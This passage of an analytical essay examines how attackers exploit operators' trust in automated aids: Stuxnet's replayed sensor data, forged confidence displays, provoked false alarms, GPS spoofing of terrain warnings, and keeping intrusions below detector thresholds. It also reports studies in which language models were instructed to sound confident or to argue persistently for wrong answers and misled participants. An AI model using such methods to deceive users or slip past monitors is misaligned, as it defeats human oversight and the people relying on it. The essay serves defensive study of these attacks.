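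The Natanz plant enriched uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of fragile centrifuges, arranged in groups of 164 called cascades. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, a protection system closed the valves around it so that the rest could keep running. If gas pressure built up, the system vented the gas.

An early version of Stuxnet, in circulation by 2007, turned this protection system against the plant. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reconstructs the sequence from the code. The software waited about 30 days, until the cascades were running steadily, and took 21 snapshots of the sensor values, one second apart. During the attack it replayed these snapshots while closing valves so that gas could flow into the cascade but not out. The code allowed for the pressure to reach five times its normal level, at which the gas might turn solid. This phase could last about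 two hours.

Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, adds that the recorded values went to the plant's legitimate control program as well as to the control-room screens. The screens correctly displayed what the controllers supplied, but the attackers had forged the data before it reached them. This deceived both the operators and the alarm software. An operator who took the silent alarms as confirmation of the screen would have been mistaken, because both relied on the same false data. If operators had tried to adjust the valves anyway, the attackers' code would have blocked them, as Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* explains.

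The operators would have seen normal pressures and a screen of dots, green for each centrifuge that was running and grey for each that the system had isolated. A few grey dots were not unusual, and some appear in official press photographs of the Iranian president's visit in 2008. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* cites officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency who put the failure rate at up to ten per cent a year. Years of breakdowns had probably already accustomed the staff to broken centrifuges, so the attackers did not need to make them seem normal.

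A pressure gauge that did not depend on the infected controllers would have exposed the attack, but other instruments nearby might not have. Langner suspects that the attackers also falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that the separate devices controlling the exhaust valves registered any pressure as normal.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5* describes the vibration sensor as the most important one for detecting a centrifuge that is about to crash. The attackers seem to have known this, since Langner believes they monitored vibration themselves so they could stop before they destroyed hundreds of machines at once and gave themselves away. The recorded sensor readings repeated exactly every 21 seconds, while real readings fluctuate, so a program that looked for repetition could in principle have detected the recording,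 provided it saw the data at full precision.

The later and better-known version of Stuxnet, which changed the speed of the centrifuges, suspended the legitimate program on the controller. Langner shows that it did not replay recorded readings, although popular accounts often say it did. Any screen that took its figures from the controller's memory would have kept showing the last speed stored there. Because the centrifuges normally ran at a constant 63,000 revolutions per minute, a frozen figure would have looked normal. Meanwhile, the attack raised their speed to 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a stop and then brought them back up to speed.

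It is not clear whether anyone at Natanz watched rotor speed on a screen. But Langner points out that staff in the hall could have heard 164 centrifuges slow down together if they had taken off their ear protection.

Outsiders don't know how much damage either version did. At least 11 cascades in one part of the plant had serious problems between November 2009 and late January 2010, which fits the timing of the later version, but Langner warns that the problems reported in 2009 could have had other causes. The technical accounts reconstruct the attack from the code and from what is known of the plant, so they establish what the attackers meant the operators to see, but what the operators believed can only be inferred.

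The yacht's crew made an error of commission because they acted on a false reading. The attackers at Natanz wanted the operators to make an error of omission, so they only had to make the display look normal.

### A less accurate aid behind the same display

Human-factors specialists often recommend showing operators information about why an aid might be wrong, such as the age of its data. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, point out that an adversary can exploit these "transparency cues" by removing them, or by making the aid less accurate while keeping the cues the same. They assume that the adversary can carry out only a limited number of such disruptions and ask how the adversary could best use them.

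One experiment used a simulated operator, whose task was to find a red circle in an aerial image with help from one of two assistants. The automated assistant gave a direction immediately but was right only 70 per cent of the time, while a human commander took five seconds and was always right. Data more than 24 hours old, or detection of the target by only one sensor, was a cue that the automated assistant would be wrong.

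The simulated operator stores each experience as a set of cues, a choice and an outcome, and bases its next choice on similar experiences. How easily it recalls experience *i* depends on the activation

A(i) = log( Σ t(j)^(−d) ) + noise

where each t(j) is the time since an occurrence of that experience and d, set at 0.5, is the rate of forgetting. An occurrence 40 minutes ago adds half as much to the sum as one 10 minutes ago. Frequent and recent experiences therefore dominate. Before any attack, the simulation's choices and its estimates of the assistant's reliability were close to those of 16 people who had done the task.

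Lebiere and colleagues then made the automated assistant fail on a random tenth of the occasions when it would have been right, which lowered its overall reliability from 70 to about 63 per cent. The cues did not reflect these failures. The simulated operator turned to the commander 8 to 12 percentage points more often, depending on which cues it had. Concentrating the same number of failures in the first third of the session increased the shift by another 7 to 9 points. Concentrating them in the middle third made little difference compared with spreading them out, so the early failures did more harm because trust had not yet formed, not because they were close together.

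The most effective way to increase reliance on the automated assistant was to sabotage the commander. When the commander failed early in the session, the simulated operator's use of the commander fell from 28 to 10 per cent in the condition that showed only the age of the data. The operator's estimate of the assistant's reliability also fell, from 0.77 to 0.69, but its reliance on the assistant rose because the commander now seemed even worse. An organisation that protects only the aid, and not the people or instruments an operator would otherwise turn to, remains vulnerable to this kind of attack.

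These are predictions from a model, not observations of people under attack, as Lebiere and colleagues acknowledge. The task also gave immediate feedback. An operator who followed a false direction found no target there, so hidden failures soon produced distrust. At Natanz, the feedback itself was false. The same kind of attack could therefore produce unjustified distrust in operators who see the results of the aid's errors and unjustified trust in those who don't.

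### How much a high reading is worth

The effect of forging a confidence display can be worked out exactly. Suppose an aid is right 80 per cent of the time, and shows "high confidence" for 90 per cent of its right answers and 10 per cent of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer with a high reading is right is

P(right | high) = (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.72 / 0.74 ≈ 97.3%

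Now suppose an attacker can force a high reading in half of the cases where the aid would be wrong. The other half of the errors still show a high reading 10 per cent of the time, so the proportion of wrong answers with a high reading rises from 0.1 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The calculation becomes

P(right | high) = 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.55 × 0.2) = 0.72 / 0.83 ≈ 86.7%

The table shows the same figures for 1,000 answers and adds a column for an attacker who can force a high reading on every error.

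| | No attack | Half of errors forced high | All errors forced high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers shown as high | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| Wrong answers shown as high | 20 | 110 | 200 |
| High readings that are right | 97.3% | 86.7% | 78.3% |
| Low readings that are right | 30.8% | 47.1% | 100% |

Errors make up 2.7 per cent of high readings before the attack and 13.3 per cent when the attacker forces half of all errors to produce a high reading. Each high reading looks the same as before. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a high reading is when the answer is right than when it is wrong, falls from 9 (0.9 / 0.1) to about 1.6 (0.9 / 0.55).

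If the attacker can give every wrong answer a high reading, answers with high readings are right slightly less often than the aid's average of 80 per cent, and answers with low readings are always right.

An operator who accepts high readings would still be right 86.7 per cent of the time in the middle column. But the attacker chooses which errors to disguise, and can save them for the decisions that matter most.

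The attack does leave a trace, because the attacker adds high readings without removing any, which raises their share from 74 to 83 per cent of all answers. An operator can't see this on any single screen, but someone who kept count would see the excess reach two standard deviations after about 95 answers, assuming the cases were otherwise similar. An aid that classifies thousands of objects a day would soon produce that many, but the check would be too slow to help with one that makes a few critical recommendations a year.

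An attacker can also forge readings to make operators distrust the aid. If the attacker forces a low reading on half of the aid's right answers, an operator who rejects everything marked low will reject 440 right answers in 1,000 instead of 80.

### How people respond to displayed confidence

The calculation assumes that operators act on the confidence figure. Researchers have studied whether they do, but mostly without considering an attacker. Earlier work treated the display as a remedy for automation bias, and one study found that pilots who saw an aid's confidence updated in real time were less likely to follow it blindly. Some more recent experiments use a system's own expressions of confidence, which are not deliberately falsified but are often badly calibrated. In others, the researchers set the confidence themselves, which is closer to what an attacker would do.

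*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' internal confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. The models answered multiple-choice and trivia questions and explained their answers, and 301 participants judged from the explanations how likely each answer was to be right. Steyvers and colleagues calculated the internal confidence, which users do not normally see, from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers.

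With the models' ordinary explanations, people usually thought the answers were more reliable than they were, and they were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the study, Steyvers calls the first problem the calibration gap and the second the discrimination gap. The study measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and the participants scored about 0.59 or 0.60. Nobody was deceiving the participants; the models' internal confidence contained useful information about their errors, but their explanations did not convey it.

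In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues instructed the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of their internal confidence. People believed the answers more when the wording was more confident, for every model and both types of question. Longer explanations also increased belief, although they did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. An attacker who controlled only the tone of an aid's output could therefore change how much people believed it.

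When the researchers selected only responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Participants mostly lacked the knowledge to do better than the model, so knowing when to doubt it did not help them find the right answer. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, are several generations old, and newer ones may have different gaps. The effect of wording is likely to last longer because it depends on readers.

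In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers attached expressions of doubt to all of an AI system's wrong statements and none of its correct ones. People's acceptance of the wrong statements fell from 59 to 34 per cent, while their acceptance of correct statements hardly changed. When the system's own uncertainty determined where the doubts went, about three in ten were attached to correct statements, and the effect on acceptance was not statistically significant. The numbers were small, with 36 wrong statements in the first comparison, but the result suggests that an attacker who removed accurate warnings from an aid's output might increase acceptance of its errors.

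A low confidence score can also do harm. In a study of AI support for breast cancer diagnosis, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), users who saw low confidence trusted the system less, agreed with it less and took longer over the diagnosis. That caution is useful when the score is accurate, but if an attacker forged it, the team would lose time and good advice.

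Experiments differ on how strongly displayed confidence affects people's reliance on AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with an AI system. Its displayed confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer, but the quality of its explanation made a substantial difference. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence significantly improved the match between people's reliance and the AI's correctness. A forged confidence figure is probably most dangerous where operators have little other information to judge by.

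Displayed confidence can also affect operators' confidence in their own judgement. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, though only by a fraction of a point on a seven-point scale. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's displayed confidence and could stay there after the AI was no longer involved. In Gao and Lee's model, operators weigh their trust in the aid against their confidence in themselves. If a forged display can shift both, operators cannot treat their own confidence as an independent check on the aid.

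### Learning to correct a misleading display

The alignment that Li, Yang and colleagues found was weaker when people learned straight away whether their decisions were correct. With such feedback, people can even learn to read a misleading display. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI's answer to a visual question was right, given the AI's confidence. The question had no real answer, so only the confidence figure could help. The researchers generated the figures to be well calibrated, too high, too low or reversed (high confidence meant a wrong answer). After each judgement, participants found out whether they were correct.

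| Confidence display | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation that relates the displayed confidence c to v, the accuracy that the person perceives:

log( v / (1 − v) ) = b + w · log( c / (1 − c) )

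Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is their sensitivity to the confidence figure. If w is zero, they ignore the figure, and if it is negative, they take higher confidence as a sign that the AI is less likely to be right. After each answer, the person compares v with whether the AI was right and adjusts b and w in proportion to the error. The participants began with b at about 0.6, so they took a reading of 50 per cent to mean that the AI was right about 65 per cent of the time.

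Correcting for a display that is always too high or too low mainly requires changing b, and most people managed it. Correcting for a reversed display requires changing the sign of w, and 44 per cent of the people in that group failed to learn, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in each of the others. On average, those who failed ended with w close to zero, meaning they had stopped believing the figure but had not worked out that it was reversed.

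The conditions were generous, with immediate feedback, a constant distortion, and answers that a perfect observer could have judged correctly 97 per cent of the time. Operators often have none of these advantages. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with a language model instructed to argue for the wrong answer every time. The deception worked through conversation rather than a confidence figure. People followed the model 21 per cent of the time when they received feedback after each question, but it persuaded them 48 per cent of the time when they did not. Without feedback, they were no better at resisting it than at resisting a model that was always right. Deliberate attacks on reliance have also used persuasive explanations, as in *When AI Persuades* (2026).

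Operators who have learned to correct for one distortion in a confidence display can be misled when the distortion changes. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, the best rule for the display that understated confidence was to accept any answer shown above 25 per cent. On the display that overstated it, the confidence shown for wrong answers centred on 50 per cent. Each participant saw only one display, so the experiment did not test a switch. But if an attacker replaced the first display with the second, an operator who kept using the 25 per cent rule would accept nearly every wrong answer.

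## Manipulated alerts: false alarms and silence

Most alerts are either on or off, and the aid sounds one when a reading passes a threshold. If alerts are usually true, operators get used to acting when one sounds, a habit human-factors researchers call compliance. If the aid seldom misses anything, operators get used to relaxing when it is silent, which researchers call reliance. This is narrower than the usual sense of "reliance", which covers acting on any of an aid's output.

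An attacker can exploit an operator's habit of acting on alerts or of assuming that all is well without them. A single false alert can make an operator who trusts it do something harmful, such as firing a missile or abandoning a landing. A long series of false alerts can lead the operator to ignore a true one. The absence of alerts helps an attacker who can stay below the alert threshold, because an operator waiting for an alert has little reason to look at the raw data. The forged readings at Natanz also kept the alarms silent.

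### The cry-wolf effect and probability matching

People who have heard many false alarms respond more slowly to the next alarm, or not at all. Two experiments published in 1995 measured this cry-wolf effect.

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995), Getty, Swets and colleagues varied the share of warnings that were true and timed people's responses. People mostly responded at once when at least 39 per cent of the warnings were true, but became clearly slower when only 25 per cent were.

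In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 90 per cent of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. The rest answered all of them or none.

Probability matching is a poor strategy for anyone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of the alarms are true, a person who ignores them all is right 75 per cent of the time. A person who matches that rate by answering a random quarter of them is right 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5 per cent of the time.

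A later experiment suggests that fewer people match probabilities than the averages imply. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant while doing mental arithmetic. A red light marked a container as faulty and a green light marked it as acceptable. The students could not check the lights. Depending on the group, 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the red lights were correct, and the students knew their group's figure.

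In the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, the average response rates looked like probability matching, which means answering alarms at the rate they are true. But of the 35 students in those groups, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 3 answered nearly all of them, and only 16 fell in between. The students in between mostly answered more alarms than they would have under probability matching. When half the alarms were true, for example, they answered about two-thirds.

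Whether people can check an alarm may explain part of the difference between studies. Manzey and colleagues cite a later review by Bliss, in which at most 12 per cent of people gave all-or-nothing responses when they could check alarms against other information, compared with up to 52 per cent when they could not. An attacker would benefit from knowing whether the operator on duty still answers some alerts, because an operator who answers a fifth of them might respond to a true one, while an operator who has stopped answering almost certainly won't.

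In the group where only 10 per cent of red lights were correct, 98 per cent of green lights were correct, and every student accepted them. They ignored most red lights, answering about 16 per cent by the second half of the experiment. Since they usually did nothing whichever light came on, they were nearly working without an alarm. Some students began to doubt the green light only in the groups where it was right less than 80 per cent of the time.

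Researchers disagree about how separate compliance and reliance are. One theory holds that false alarms weaken compliance and missed events weaken reliance, and some experiments support it. In others, false alarms also made people less willing to relax when the system was quiet. If that happens outside the laboratory, an attacker who floods operators with false alerts, hoping to slip past later, could become easier to catch because the operators would be watching the raw data.

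In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let people check each alarm against other data, and the cry-wolf effect shrank greatly. Making the check more laborious did not change that result, but adding another task did. An independent source of data therefore seems to be a good defence against false alarms as long as operators have time to consult it. An attacker who can produce many alerts can use up that time.

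### What one alert is worth

The share of alerts that are true depends on how rare the danger is as well as on the detector. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 events are hostile. A detector catches 90 per cent of the hostile events, which is 9, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the remaining 9,990, which is about 100. Then

share of alerts that are true = 9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8.3%

This detector classifies 99 per cent of events correctly, yet eleven of every twelve of its alerts are false. Getty and colleagues point out that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings.

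Now an opponent provokes another 300 false alerts, for instance by sending harmless traffic that resembles an attack:

share of alerts that are true = 9 / (9 + 400) ≈ 2.2%

The detector is unchanged and still catches nine in ten hostile events, but each alert is now about a quarter as likely to be real as it was before.

An operator who starts ignoring alerts at this point may be acting reasonably. Let p be the chance that an alert is true, M the cost of ignoring a true alert and F the cost of answering a false one. Answering is worthwhile when

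p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

In the chemical-plant experiment, participants lost as many points for a missed danger as for a wasted response, so the best policy was to ignore alarms whenever fewer than half were true. In most real work, a missed danger does far more harm than a wasted response. If it does 20 times as much harm, an operator should answer any alert with more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 4.8 per cent) of being true. The operator should therefore answer every alert when 8.3 per cent are true. If an opponent lowers that share to 2.2 per cent, an operator with the same values should answer none of them, unless something else distinguishes the true ones.

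This kind of attack has to be much larger when a miss would be catastrophic. If missing a true alert is 100 times as harmful as answering a false one, the opponent needs about 800 extra false alerts, not 300, before ignoring alerts becomes the better policy. But investigating the extra alerts also takes time. At ten minutes each, 109 alerts take about 18 hours and 409 take about 68. A team that can't spare 68 hours has to leave some alerts uninvestigated, even if answering them all would be the better policy.

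The calculation also assumes the number of hostile events is known, but a flood of alerts is a reason to revise that number. If false alerts arise independently, a detector that averages 100 of them will usually produce between 80 and 120. If it produces 400, the operator should suspect that the equipment has failed or that someone is interfering with it. Ignoring the flood is therefore unreasonable, even when ignoring each alert would be reasonable. An opponent can make the change harder to notice by increasing the number of alerts slowly, so that each day's count is close to the previous day's.

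### The Channel Dash and October 1973

German forces did something similar to British radar in February 1942, when the battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau and the cruiser Prinz Eugen left Brest, in occupied France, and sailed home through the English Channel. Jamming would normally have warned the British that the Germans were hiding something. But in the preceding weeks the Germans had jammed the coastal radars for short periods, gradually increasing the interference. The operators got used to it and, in the U.S. Army's account, attributed it to the atmosphere, so heavy interference no longer seemed unusual on the day of the breakout.

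The ships passed Dover in daylight before the British could organise an effective attack, partly because of the jamming. Radar sets on British patrol aircraft had also failed the night before, and British commanders expected the ships to reach Dover in the dark. It is hard to say how much longer the warning would have been if the radar operators had recognised the jamming.

In 1973, Egypt used repeated false alarms against human analysts rather than a machine, mobilising troops near the Suez Canal several times without attacking. Israel responded to one of these mobilisations, in the spring, with costly preparations for war. When Egyptian forces gathered again in the autumn, Israeli intelligence judged that they were probably holding another exercise, but Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

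The judgement resembles the operator's calculation above, because mobilising reserves for nothing was expensive and the previous warnings had been false. But Israeli analysts also believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had better means of striking deep inside Israel. The repeated mobilisations reinforced this existing belief, so the case can't show how well repetition works on people with no opinion. The case is useful mainly as an analogy for automated aids. An aid that correctly reported every mobilisation would have given its users the same series of apparently false warnings.

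### False terrain warnings in airliners

Airline pilots are now losing trust in automated alerts. A ground proximity warning system warns pilots when they are dangerously close to the ground, most urgently with the words "pull up". The basic version measures height with a radio altimeter, which bounces a signal off the ground. The enhanced version also compares the aircraft's position, taken from satellite navigation, with a terrain database, so that it can warn of a mountain ahead. If spoofing shifts that position, the system may warn of a mountain that is nowhere near the aircraft.

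Interference with satellite navigation has become common around conflict zones. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, gives the rate at which aircraft in its data programme lost their GPS signal:

| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
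| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

These figures mostly describe lost signals rather than false ones, and IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), written by 950 pilots, controllers and other specialists, put the number of spoofed flights at about 1,500 a day in the summer of 2024, up from 300 earlier that year. Hunt's 2026 CNN report, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, says GPS interference affects around 900 flights a day. The two daily figures may not measure the same thing, so the lower one is not proof that the problem has shrunk.

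Spoofing causes false terrain warnings on only some of the flights it affects. According to OPSGROUP, one air traffic control centre recorded 2,021 reports of jamming and spoofing in the first seven months of 2024 and classified 595 of them as spoofing. The centre had 36 reports of terrain warnings caused by spoofing and 8 of aircraft climbing without clearance, though OPSGROUP thinks many cases went unreported.

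Pilots who obey a false warning can create a new danger. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a July bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency, reports that false "pull up" alerts have led some crews to climb steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. Cockpit systems also give terrain warnings priority over warnings of other aircraft. A crew climbing in response to a false terrain alert may therefore have less warning of an aircraft above them. Even so, EASA does not consider the situation unsafe enough to require mandatory action.

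OPSGROUP found that false alerts are now so common that other pilots treat warnings with suspicion and react late. Some crews reported missing valid warnings of other kinds because spoofing had set off so many alerts at once. Ron Hay, president of the international pilots' federation, told CNN that the warnings were "becoming normalized" and that pilots might lose trust in critical safety systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guide for pilots, summarised in the RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), also lists mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts among the possible effects of interference.

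This evidence comes from incident reports, expert judgement and a survey of almost 2,000 people, most of them pilots, who chose to take part. Three-quarters of respondents had experienced spoofing, a much larger share than would be expected among pilots generally. The evidence shows that many pilots are worried and that some have changed how they respond, but it does not measure how many seconds the average crew now loses. Hay himself described the problem as an operational headache that passengers did not need to worry about.

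Distrust can also spread to alerts that spoofing does not affect. OPSGROUP is particularly concerned that crews will take the basic warnings less seriously, even though these can work without a satellite position. A pilot who hears "pull up" has to work out quickly which part of the system produced it, and may not do so after hearing false warnings from the enhanced version all week.

The absence of a warning has also become a less reliable sign of safety. IATA lists both false calls and "no calls" as effects of interference, and Coen George of the Dutch airline pilots' association described missing warnings as "equally dangerous" in The Irish Times' *You can no longer fully trust your onboard systems* (2025). After spoofing, the look-ahead function may still not work even when the GPS signal seems to have recovered. Many pilots wrongly believe they can protect it by telling the flight computer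 to stop using GPS. They may then fly towards high ground at night thinking the system would warn them.

Slides from the FAA advise pilots to trust their instruments and follow standard procedures, but add that a pilot who gets repeated false warnings must either ignore them or carry out the required evasive manoeuvres. A manager at a European airline described a compromise to the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Dawn. Crews obey the first alarm, even if they can see it is false, and then analyse the situation. If the alarm recurs and they have found no danger, they turn it off and rely on the remaining systems.

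That is a sensible response to accidental interference, because the first alarm might be true and a crew that keeps abandoning the same approach will eventually run short of fuel. But an attacker who knew the rule could predict that the first false alarm would cause a manoeuvre and that the second might leave the aircraft without the warning.

OPSGROUP recommends that pilots pause briefly, perhaps for five seconds, to consider the altitude, the weather and what they can see, instead of climbing immediately as they are now taught. An aircraft descending at 700 feet a minute, which is normal on approach, loses about 60 feet in that time. That loss is usually acceptable over flat ground, but rising ground reduces the aircraft's clearance further. The pause also helps only if the crew have something reliable to look at.

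OPSGROUP found no case of anyone deliberately targeting a civilian aircraft. The interference comes mainly from armed forces trying to divert drones and missiles, and it affects airliners incidentally. Nobody is therefore choosing the time or place of the false warnings for its effect on the crew.

### Thirty pilots under deliberate attack

Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019), in *Safety vs. Security*, tested how pilots respond when an attacker chooses the timing of false alarms. In a flight simulator, they gave 30 qualified Airbus A320 pilots false alarms from two safety systems.

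In one scenario, the terrain alarm sounded at about 500 feet as the pilot came in to land. Twenty of the 30 pilots broke off the landing and climbed, and many later said they had done so automatically. When the alarm sounded again on their second approach, only one of those 20 climbed away again, while eight landed despite the alarm and 11 switched the system off. In all, 12 pilots switched it off during the scenario, and none of them would have trusted it later in the flight.

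The other scenario used the collision avoidance system, which detects nearby aircraft and, if one gets too close, instructs the pilot to climb or descend. Pilots must follow the instruction within seconds. Smith and colleagues set up ten encounters with aircraft that did not exist. Most pilots obeyed several instructions and then turned the system down:

- 26 of the 30 reduced it to a setting that shows traffic but gives no instructions, or to a lower one. Those who chose the traffic-only setting did so after an average of 4.5 instructions.
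- 11 of those 26 ended with the system on standby, where it does not detect other aircraft at all.
- The other four left it fully on. Three of them suspected that the alerts were false but thought it riskier to turn the system down, and the fourth did not know about the traffic-only setting.

Smith and colleagues had predicted before the experiment that pilots would obey three or four instructions before losing patience, which is close to what happened. The same operators at first manoeuvred as the attacker wanted and later disabled a safety system, which also helped the attacker.

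The pilots who silenced the terrain alarm had good reasons, since they were sure of their position and could see the ground was not rising towards them. Silencing it solved the immediate problem but removed a protection they might have needed on the next approach. In the collision scenario, pilots had less reason to switch off the alerts, because a pilot can't easily rule out another aircraft by looking.

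The simulator was built from two gaming computers, and each pilot flew without a real co-pilot, who might have disagreed. The pilots knew the study was about cyberattacks, but not which attacks to expect or when. Knowing this probably made them quicker to suspect the alarms than an ordinary crew would be, so the number who obeyed the first terrain warning is more striking than the number who later rejected it.

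### Approval requests and security alerts

Repeated requests can also wear people down until they say yes, which security specialists call approval fatigue. Many organisations protect accounts by asking the owner to approve each password login on their phone. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger one request after another. Most people refuse the first few, but someone may eventually approve one by reflex, by mistake, or to stop the notifications.

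The pilots in the simulator ended up rejecting the alerts, while repeated prompts on a phone can end with the user approving one. In both cases, tired people tend to choose whatever ends the interruption with the least effort. In a cockpit that may be a switch that disables the warning, and on a phone it may be the "approve" button. Designers help attackers when they make the unsafe response the easiest one.

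Alert fatigue is the corresponding problem in security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's computers for signs of intrusion. Monitoring software gives them more alerts than they can investigate thoroughly, and most turn out to be harmless. An intruder can add to these by setting off conspicuous but unimportant alerts while doing something less noticeable elsewhere. The analysts may well notice the flood and even recognise it as an attack, but they still have to decide which alerts to investigate first.

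Unlike the students in the chemical plant, analysts can usually check an alert against other records. Manzey and colleagues' results suggest that this should greatly reduce the cry-wolf effect, but their results on workload suggest that a flood of alerts could remove much of that benefit. Results from students watching coloured lights are an imperfect guide to how trained analysts behave. Analysts can also group similar alerts and dismiss them together, which saves time, but they may then dismiss alerts about an intruder whose activity resembles the harmless ones without reading them.

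### Where to set the threshold

An organisation with too many false alerts can raise the threshold, so that the detector needs stronger evidence before it sounds. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of separating signals from noise, gives the price. It describes a detector's sensitivity as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alert rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves d′ the same. The detector in the earlier example, with a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alert rate of 1 per cent, has a d′ of about 3.6. The table shows what it does at other thresholds, again with 10 hostile events in 10,000. The last column adds 300 provoked alerts, on the assumption that the opponent can make the false signals strong enough to pass any of the thresholds.

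| False-alert rate | Hostile events caught | False alerts | Alerts that are true | Alerts that are true with 300 provoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.8 | 500 | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 9.0 | 100 | 8.3% | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 7.0 | 10 | 41% | 2.2% |
| 0.01% | 4.6 | 1 | 82% | 1.5% |

Without an opponent, raising the threshold from the 1 per cent setting to the 0.1 per cent setting looks attractive. False alerts fall from 100 to 10, and two in five alerts are real. However, three in ten hostile events go unnoticed instead of one in ten.

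Raising the threshold is a worse trade-off against an intruder who can adapt. The table is based on hostile events that vary randomly in strength, but an intruder can learn roughly where the threshold is and stay below it. A higher threshold then lets the intruder do more without triggering an alert. The slow false drift on the yacht escaped Bhatti and Humphreys's detector by staying below its threshold.

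Operators would learn little from experience about such an attack. At the 1 per cent setting, the detector is normally right 99.99 per cent of the time when it raises no alert. If an intruder keeps all ten hostile events below the threshold, that figure falls only to 99.90 per cent. Operators see false alerts, but they may never learn of a missed event unless it causes visible damage or the organisation checks with planted test events.

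Raising the threshold also does little against alerts that an opponent deliberately provokes. With 300 of these added, the share of true alerts is 2.2 per cent at both of the middle settings, because the higher threshold removes ordinary false alerts but leaves the provoked ones. The organisation misses two more hostile events in every ten, and its alerts are no more credible. An opponent might even provoke alerts hoping that the defenders will raise the threshold, and then carry out the real attack below it.

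## Track records and the timing of failures

A good track record is reassuring only if nobody is choosing when the aid fails. An attacker who controls some of the failures can hold them back until an important decision, after a long run of successes. Or the attacker can make the aid fail early and conspicuously, so that the operator stops using an aid that would have helped for years. Which plan does more harm depends partly on how people adjust their trust after each success or failure.

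### How outcomes change trust

In the memory experiment reported in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, people picked which of two pictures they had seen before, received an aid's advice and then picked again. They learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The table shows the average change in their trust.

| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Change in trust |
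|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

On average across the rows, one failure cancelled nearly three successes. The same paper describes an older experiment by Lee and Moray with a similar pattern. People ran a simulated pasteurisation plant over three days, and their trust rose slowly while a pump worked and dropped sharply after each of its two faults.

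The outcome also affected how people judged the advice. When the aid contradicted a correct first answer, trust fell by 5.0 points if the person gave in and by 3.7 if they kept their answer, although the advice was equally bad in both cases. If this result carries over to real work, an attacker's test of whether an operator will accept a false output reduces trust in the aid less when the operator rejects the output than when they accept it.

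People also compared the aid with themselves. Correct advice raised their trust more when their own first answer had been wrong (1.9 points) than when it had been right (1.2). Wrong advice seemed to lower their trust more when their first answer had been right (5.0 points against 4.2), but that difference was only marginally significant.

Despite these biases, trust ended up roughly in line with the aid's reliability. People whose aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time finished with average trust of about 57, 74 and 82, respectively. So operators can still get some use from a track record, and attackers can exploit trust mainly by choosing which failures occur and in what order.

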